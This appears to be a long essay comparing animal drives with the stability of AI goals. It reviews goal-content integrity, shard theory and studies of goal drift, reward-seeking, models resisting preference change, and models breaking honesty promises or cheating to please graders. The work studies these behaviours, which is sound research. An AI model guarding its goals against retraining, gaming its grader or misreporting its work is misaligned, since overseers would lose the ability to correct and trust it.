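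Suppose the robot has time for 100 games. With its present utility function, U, it would play 100 games of chess. With the new one, V, it would play 60 of chess and 40 of checkers, and would be just as satisfied. But it has to decide now, while it still has U, and U counts the change as a loss of 40 games. In general,

expected U if the agent keeps U ≥ expected U if the agent switches to V

This holds because an agent that keeps U will choose whatever plan scores best on U, and no plan it would choose under V can score higher on U. The calculation assumes that switching itself brings no benefit, and that the agent has a utility function, knows what it is, and can foresee what it would do with a different one.

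Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its subgoals whenever it learns something useful. Both writers list exceptions, in which an agent changes its goals because its present goals favor the change. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro adds that an agent might start to value revenge in order to deter attackers, or delete a part of its utility function that took up a lot of storage and was unlikely to matter. In the 2013 statement, a system is so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

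Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, since people don't have a drive to fill out a tax return, even though doing so serves many of their goals. The distinction matters a great deal for the comparison with animals, because hunger keeps returning whether or not the animal sees any point in it, whereas a machine that guarded its goals would do so because it had worked out that they were less likely to be achieved if it lost them.

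No animal is known to guard its drives in this way. A jay's urge to hide food lasts without the jay doing anything to preserve it. Mating ends a male mouse's hostility to pups within weeks, but he doesn't avoid mating to preserve that hostility. The chimpanzees that played with toys while candy piled up come closest, but they were resisting a passing temptation so they could get more candy, not protecting their taste for it.

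None of this counts against Omohundro, because the mouse doesn't know what mating will do to him and so can't try to prevent the change. The argument applies only to agents that can foresee a change in their own wants. Humans often can, and they resist some changes but accept others. Most people would refuse a pill that would turn them into murderers. Yet people who don't much like children sometimes decide to have one, expecting to love it. Bostrom suggests that such people may already value becoming a parent, or becoming someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. He may be right, but his explanation relies on a deeper want, and we should ask for independent signs of it, as with Hume's followers.

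### Whether there is a fixed goal to guard

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in the 2022 post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. AI safety researchers often picture an advanced machine as having an outer "wrapper" that contains a single final goal and decides when to use each of the machine's abilities. The abilities serve the goal and can never alter it. Humans became far more capable than other apes without such a wrapper, and our goals change over time, often with our approval. An agent that already had a wrapper would protect its goal, but this doesn't explain why it would have a wrapper. Nostalgebraist thinks the answer matters because a machine with a wrapper would inevitably be hard to align with human interests, while one without it might be open to persuasion.

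Rob Bensinger, an AI safety writer, replied that unstable goals tend to become stable. He imagines Alice, a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, and each undoes the other's work. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, or the two might agree to merge into one agent with a compromise goal. Any of these outcomes would make her goals more stable.

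Animals' goals can change, but animals don't act to protect their current goals. A virgin female mouse that tolerates pups when fed and attacks them when hungry is a little like Alice, but while fed she does nothing to prevent the later attacks. To do so, she would need to foresee the change and have some way to prevent it. Bensinger's argument therefore gives no reason to expect stable goals in a mind that lacks either ability.

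Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, answered that a learning system's values are more like a range of tendencies that depend on the situation, and that they can grow through reflection. Suppose someone with ordinary values, such as being nice and not stealing, has to choose between charities. Those values give little guidance, so the person considers utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. It helps with the choice but also has implications that conflict with the older values. The person then modifies it, restricts it to certain questions or gives it up. Pope thinks moral philosophy works like this, and that AI systems would probably do something similar by default.

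This would be a way for reasoning to produce new values, which none of the animal experiments has shown. But the person chooses the new value and adjusts it to fit the values they already hold, so at first it serves those values. It would be a revision in the strict sense only if it later led the person to stop caring about something they had valued for its own sake.

Bodily needs fit the wrapper picture better than moral values do. Argument can change which political causes people support, but it hardly ever changes whether they feel thirst. Humans may have a few fixed goals like those of animals, along with many looser ones that nostalgebraist is right to emphasize. An AI system could have both kinds, only one, or neither.

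### What corresponds to a drive in a trained machine?

Geoffrey Miller compares genes to AI developers and brains to AI systems. Genes are slow and stupid compared with the brains they produce, yet most brains do roughly what helps their genes spread. Miller thinks they manage this through many specific motives, such as those for feeding, mating and avoiding predators. An animal couldn't learn how to choose a mate from its reproductive success, for example, because that feedback would come much too late. He concludes that engineers should distrust any plan to align AI with one master goal. He also warns that an enormous number of animals with bad motives died before evolution found ones that work.

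The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that all this failure tells us little about how hard the problem is, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error on a vast scale, even problems an engineer would find easy. His reply seems right, and it considerably weakens Miller's warning, though not the case for having many motives.

Byrnes thinks that much of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life, while older parts such as the hypothalamus and brainstem steer the learning with inborn rewards and reflexes. In mice, for example, one of these older regions detects a dark shape growing larger overhead and triggers a dash for safety. Byrnes thinks the human hypothalamus, written as a computer program, might take a few thousand lines, which is a lot for a reward function but very little for a mind. Some of the rewards change on an inborn schedule, as with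 sexual desire at puberty. In his view, an animal's goals are rigid because thinking happens mostly in one system and the rewards come mostly from another.

Shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner, puts more weight on what the learner comes to value through its rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a person's values as "shards", which are influences on their decisions that become active in particular contexts. If you tell a joke and your friend smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led you to tell it, and over time you come to care about your friend.

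Turner, writing as TurnTrout, makes a version of Omohundro's argument about a goal that a robot has learned. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Turner argues that the robot will leave the button alone even if it later understands what the button does, whereas many people expect a clever robot to seize it. In his account, pressing the button has strengthened whatever was going on in the robot when it picked up trash, which probably had to do with trash. A robot that understands the button will foresee that pressing it would make the robot care about buttons and neglect the trash.

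Rats with electrodes in their brains have pressed a lever for stimulation so persistently that they ignored food and sex. They are not a clear counterexample to Turner, because they had no way to foresee what the lever would do to them. Turner would keep a similar button away from a robot until it could predict the effect of pressing it, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

Turner's argument is well known, but it covers only certain methods of reinforcement learning. He now accepts that a language model might think about reward from the start of such training, because it has already read a great deal about it, and that training could then strengthen those thoughts. *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that his claim fails even for the methods he had in mind, because training can produce a system that itself learns to seek reward.

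Miller and the shard theorists also disagree about how much of the mind is innate. Miller accuses them of treating it as a blank slate with a few crude rewards. The sign-tracking rats seem to partly support both sides. They learned to want a lever, as shard theorists would expect, but they learned this because food was already rewarding.

Much of the dispute depends on whether training an AI system is compared to evolution or to learning within one life. If training corresponds to evolution, the finished system is like a newborn animal, and its trained tendencies correspond to drives. If it corresponds to learning within one life, the reward function corresponds to the drives, and the system's goals are more like a person's fondness for a friend. Byrnes prefers the second comparison, and one of Pope's essays in the 2022 *Shard Theory* series is titled "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI".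 The choice matters because an animal's learned wants are much easier to change than its hunger. For example, a rat can lose its taste for sucrose after falling ill once, but it will continue to get hungry.

### Agents that work out what their goals are

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, described a further possibility in 2025 for language-model agents, which use a model trained on text to carry out long tasks by themselves. To do such tasks well, an agent has to work out the purpose of each step, tracing each subgoal to the goal behind it until it reaches its most basic goals. These aren't written down and exist only as tendencies in its trained weights, so the agent has to interpret them. It might conclude that its real goal is something its developers never intended. If it has enough memory to keep that conclusion, its later behavior may change too. Herd stresses that the outcome is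 hard to predict, and the agent might equally conclude that it should go on being helpful.

One reader objected that reasoning about a goal doesn't give anyone the power to change it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop. Herd pointed to hunger strikers, who reason about what matters to them and sometimes die for it. Strictly speaking, hunger strikers suppress the drive to eat, because they still get hungry. Herd accepted part of the objection and, in much of his text, replaced "changing" goals with "reinterpreting" them.

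Reinterpretation resembles Hume's example of the longed-for fruit, since the agent changes its mind about what would satisfy it. That may not reassure the people it affects, because an agent that is wrong about its goals can behave just like one with new goals. Animals offer no guidance on this kind of error, because a jay has no instructions to misinterpret.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

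An animal's reward system is part of its brain and stays active throughout its life. The hypothalamus goes on producing hunger whatever the cortex concludes, which helps explain why intelligent animals still get hungry. A language model normally has no separate reward system while in use. Its developers applied a reward function during training, and whatever goals resulted are in the same network that does the reasoning. We therefore can't infer that an AI system can't change its goals by reasoning just because an animal can't. The inference would be more reasonable for a machine of the kind Byrnes describes, with a separate reward system that stays active. Even in people, the separation between reward and reasoning may be incomplete, since Ainslie (2024) argues that the reward process is more plastic than researchers generally recognize.

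Experimenters can change an animal's drives with light, hormones or breeding, and the animal can neither ask for this nor prevent it. Developers can likewise retrain a model, so a model's goal, like an animal's, may resist reasoning and still yield to outside interference. But the comparison holds only for systems that don't anticipate the interference. A mouse can't plan around an experiment it knows nothing about. Omohundro expects an intelligent machine to treat any barrier to changing its own code as a problem to solve, and it might treat an unwanted change by its developers the same way.

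The comparison is also weaker because a language model, unlike a rat, can read an argument against what it is doing. The failure to find animals that revise their drives by reasoning is therefore weak evidence about language models. Humans are a closer comparison, though a model may discuss an argument fluently without changing what it does.

Animals also never stop learning. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts this with a language model that starts up from fixed weights, processes some text and then ends. While the weights are fixed, reasoning can't change them, which gives the model a kind of stability that no animal has, though its behavior can still shift with what it reads or keeps in its notes. If training continues, the model's goals may be less stable than an animal's drives. Ackley and Littman's agents learned new actions while their genes held their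 evaluations constant, but ordinary training can adjust any of a model's weights, including those that encode its goals. That hunger persists through a lifetime of learning is therefore no reason to expect a model's goals to persist through further training.

Karpathy thinks the most important difference between animals and language models is what shaped their minds. Natural selection favored bodies that survived, and left animals with strong drives for things such as status, dominance and reproduction. Developers train language models to imitate human text, then to complete tasks for reward, and companies select among versions partly by how much people use them. We should therefore not expect a model to fear death or want power just because animals do. Karpathy adds that the contrast is less clear because models have absorbed so much human writing, and might pick up something like those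 motives from it.

Evolution and AI training both select for behavior and have no direct access to a system's goals. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced animals that want food and sex. Turner makes the same point about training with the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever it reaches a goal. If the goal is the only red object around, the training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Good behavior in training is therefore compatible with several goals, which may lead to different behavior later.

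Jacob Cannell accepts that humans don't aim at spreading their genes but denies that this was a failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he points out that humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. Critics replied that selection doesn't necessarily favor large populations. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring will spread even if every copy makes the whole species slightly less fertile. Many people who choose small families knowingly do badly at spreading their own genes relative to others. Cannell answers that humans are a success by any reasonable measure and that the exact one hardly matters. But even if he is right, population size isn't evidence of goal stability, because a species could become just as numerous whether its members' wants stayed fixed or changed every year.

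## Tests of goal stability in AI systems

Researchers can test directly whether an AI system keeps its goals, but what they learn depends on where the goal came from. Someone may write a goal into a prompt, the text a language model reads before it acts, without changing the model itself. Training changes the model and can dispose it to act in certain ways whatever the prompt. A model might also reason its way to a different goal, which would be the closest counterpart to an animal revising a drive. Most experiments so far study goals that come from prompts or training.

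### Keeping to a goal in a prompt

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt told each model either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. The researchers then used news stories and emails from staff and investors to pressure the model toward the other goal, but never ordered it to switch. They measured drift by comparing the model's purchases with those it made without pressure, on a scale where 1 was the worst possible score. A model that put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure scored 0.2.

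The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply gave profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it gave lower emissions. A prompt telling them to ignore everything except their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Under the plain profit prompt, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. The researchers noticed that emails worked best when they appealed to a model's helpfulness. An employee who received many such emails might reasonably conclude that the fund's priorities had changed, so some of this drift may be the kind of reinterpretation Herd described.

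Another experiment tested something like Allport's idea that means can turn into ends. Researchers prompted the models to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to concentrate on cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, some after 64 rounds of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

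Follow-up tests suggest that the drifting models had something more like a habit than a new goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so the models had not just lost track of a distant instruction. The researchers then replaced the models' past responses with random strings. The more random strings a model had in its context, the worse it pursued its goal afterward, as if it were copying the pattern. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

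A well-practiced rat also tends to repeat what it has done before. But the rat's habit is stored in its brain, and a fresh conversation would have removed the model's, which was only in the transcript. The models that drifted most tended to name the wrong goal when the researchers asked them at the end, which a habit of buying certain stocks doesn't explain by itself.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these drifted over 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal, and showed it GPT-4o mini's past decisions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before answering usually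 identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

The researchers also rewrote the prompt after 15 rounds, replacing the goal of profit with lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The test resembles outcome devaluation experiments, in which some rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The likeness is loose, because a full rat has lost its appetite, whereas these models had only a new instruction above a long record of pursuing profit. The models that persisted may have failed to detect the change, or they may have given the record more weight. Either way, their persistence was a fault, because they were no longer following their instructions.

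Reasoning helped Claude follow the goal in its prompt, and there is no sign that it led Claude to question that goal. The standard Claude and the Gemini models had ignored the emails and news stories but usually gave in when a user simply stated the opposite goal, so their resistance did not extend to every kind of pressure. Another model's record affected models quite differently in a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told them to put insured patients first, than in the trading simulation, so results from one setting may not carry over to others.

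### More consistent preferences in larger models

Models also express preferences that no prompt gave them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a single utility function. If a model picks A over B and B over C, for instance, it should also pick A over C. More capable models tended to make more consistent choices and to express more opposition to having their preferences changed. The researchers conclude that developers may have to shape a model's values directly, because adjusting its behavior may not be enough.

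Capable models may choose more consistently only because they make fewer careless errors. Asking a model to choose between two outcomes can also produce a ranking where the model would otherwise show no preference. A model that objects to a change of values when asked has not acted to prevent one.

Even perfectly consistent preferences can change. Heiji, the capuchin whose taste in food reversed over 16 years, could have ranked his foods consistently both before and after the reversal. Similarly, a model could have consistent preferences today and different, equally consistent ones after its next round of training.

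### Learning what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This could leave the model disposed to do its task or to do whatever it expects the grader to score highly. Both dispositions produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what models believed about their graders. In effect, they followed Heyes and Dickinson's advice for studying animals, which was to find out what the subject would have done in different circumstances.

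The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided describing how AI models responded to the preferences, so that the copies couldn't imitate the response. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the job.

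The models came from an early and a late stage of one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so the late gap is ln(87/13) − ln(9/91). Højmark and colleagues prefer log-odds for their coding-style tests because a gap in percentages has little room to grow when the percentages are near 0 or 100.

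The late model broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. The documents most affected the other copy, which became honest once it believed that honesty would score well. The late model's honesty therefore seems to have depended partly on what it expected the grader to reward.

The trend was similar on average across 14 coding tests, in which the grader and another authority disagreed over trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The models sided more with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the disagreement was between two other parties, such as users and company leaders. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom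 each model had been trained to please.

The late model resembles a goal-directed rat, whose pressing depends on what it believes pressing will bring. Devaluation can show that the rat wants the food, but this method can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A counterpart to devaluation would teach the model that the grader's verdict no longer has consequences, then test whether it still seeks approval.

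Seeking reward is also different from cheating. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably catch it. Conversely, a simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points exploits its reward without having any concept of reward. Still, the two can be connected. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned through training to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

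These results fit Turner's later view that training could strengthen a language model's existing thoughts about reward, but they may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may have depended on something particular to OpenAI's run.

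### Why some traits spread

A trait can become more common in training although nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. If z measures a trait and w measures how much selection multiplies whatever carries it, the part of the equation that describes selection is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

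Suppose half of a model's possible answers to a question contain a bulleted list, and let z be 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. Training multiplies the likelihood of each answer by a factor w, which is 1.2 for answers with lists and 0.8 for the others. The average of w is 1 and its covariance with z is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so lists rise from 50 to 60 percent of answers. This can happen even if the grader never looked for lists, because better answers happened to contain them more often.

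The researchers illustrated this with a simple program that had 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, not on the traits themselves. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with quality and less common if they correlated negatively. This is unsurprising, because the equation gives the size of a change once the correlation between a trait and success has been measured, but it can't be used to predict which traits will correlate with success.

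Some researchers explain the floppy ears and white patches of Belyaev's foxes in a similar way. But breeding selects among whole foxes, while the "population" in training is the set of answers one model might give, so the spread of a trait is a change within that model.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which even reward-seeking that is very rare at first can become dominant if training is diverse enough. For example, if training covers a hundred kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only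 one kind is reinforced in a hundredth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced throughout.

Thirst was useful to Singh and colleagues' simulated agents because they learned slowly, whereas a model that can work out what each grader wants has less need for separate motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favor, with no special advantage over the others. What an agent notices may also affect its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features helped determine what the agents pursued.

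### Whether repeated changes undo alignment

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask what happens when developers keep modifying a system that starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves as the developers intend for the right reasons. Their alignment drift hypothesis is that if the developers' tests are fixed and unreliable, the system will generally become misaligned, even if the developers keep selecting versions that look aligned. They compare this to a warm pot cooling in a cold room. Few arrangements of a system's weights and memory are aligned, so haphazard changes will usually lead away from them. Developers can remove the misaligned versions that their tests detect, but the ones the tests miss accumulate.

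Birds that throw out odd-looking eggs create a similar problem for themselves, because the cuckoos that remain are those whose eggs look most like the host's. Unlike cuckoo eggs, which come from a different species, the hidden misaligned systems in this scenario descend from aligned ones.

The researchers raise a serious objection to their own argument. A system that is misaligned and hides it well is also a very specific arrangement, so it isn't obvious why random changes should produce one. The argument must also assume that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. They know of no experiment that has tested this assumption.

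Drift might also be too slow to matter. In a simulation of 10,000 agents that differed in how easily they drifted, the aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted quickly and left the steadier ones. That decline is much more gradual than if every modification had a 1 percent chance of misaligning a system, which would leave only about 37 percent of systems aligned after 100 modifications. When the starting population had fewer steady agents, misalignment had more time to build up and become undetectable.

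Another of their toy models represents training as adjusting four numbers. Each time the detector found misalignment, training corrected the model but also made the detector a little more lenient, and alignment eventually collapsed. Alignment held when corrupting the detector carried a large enough penalty, such as making the model worse at its work.

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment with real models, using dilemmas in which a model had to choose between obeying the law and protecting itself. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model hardly drifted with further training. The misalignment of gpt-4o-mini rose and then fell, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was mostly benign, although it had no training in honesty or harmlessness. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for the language-model agents they considered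 but might describe more powerful ones better.

They imagine, for example, an agent with a long-term memory that thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. Their experiment tested only changes through training, so it didn't cover an agent changing its values through its own reasoning.

### Falling back on pretraining

Most of the misbehavior that Clymer and colleagues had seen looked like behavior that reinforcement learning had rewarded, or like that of a character from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. If trained models slip back into pretraining patterns, this may be a counterpart to instinctive drift, in which the Brelands' animals slipped back into natural feeding behavior.

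The closest evidence comes from Jiaming Ji and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that aligned language models tended to revert toward their pretraining behavior when they received further training. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Ji and colleagues argue that because models learn from far more text in pretraining than in alignment training, further training disturbs the alignment much more than it disturbs the pretraining behavior.

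Pigs and language models can both evidently keep an older pattern of behavior after learning a new one. But the pigs began rooting while the Brelands were still rewarding them for carrying coins, whereas Ji's models reverted after researchers started training them on something different. The models are more like an animal that forgets a trick when a new trainer teaches it something else. A true counterpart to the pigs would be a model that learned to do a task well and then, while the task was still rewarded, lost reward because a pretraining pattern intruded. Reinforcement learning should usually correct this, because it can adjust any of the weights that produce the intrusion, while the Brelands could not adjust whatever made pigs root.

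The dispositions a model has before reinforcement learning can still shape the result, even if they don't reduce its reward. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to show how these dispositions affect what training amplifies, including a "rich-get-richer" effect. Suppose two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, and a model starts out using one of them 90 percent of the time. Training will reinforce that way nine times as often, and the model may stop using the other. The pig's inclination to root conflicted with its training because it reduced the pig's reward, but an inclination that doesn't reduce reward can shape a model's later behavior without anyone noticing a conflict.

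### A model that set its own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, help decide how training would change it. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9. Training strengthened the higher-rewarded answers among 16 to the same prompt. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model when asking for a reward that it could use the chance to shape itself; in the rest, Zhong asked only for a score.

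All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, and one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Another learned to state that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Ackley and Littman's agents would probably do much the same if they could adjust their own evaluations, but nothing in Zhong's experiment penalized a model for praising itself.

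The model's own judgments steered these changes, which makes them more self-directed than anything in the animal experiments, but they still don't look like revision through reasoning. Zhong had turned off the model's extended reasoning and gave it no criteria for its scores. If the model had been drawing conclusions about what was worth wanting, runs with the same starting point and prompts should have agreed more. It is more likely that training amplified small chance differences. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project.

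Some models also act to preserve their present values in training, as Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity would predict. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes unprompted reasoning that could help a model do so.

A better test of revision would use two copies of an agent with a long-term memory and a goal from training. Both would do the same work, but only one would read an argument against the goal. Suppose that copy later passed up chances to pursue the goal, when the argument was no longer in front of it and no instruction or further training discouraged the goal. Its own reasoning would then be a plausible cause. Researchers could then erase its memory to see whether the old goal came back.
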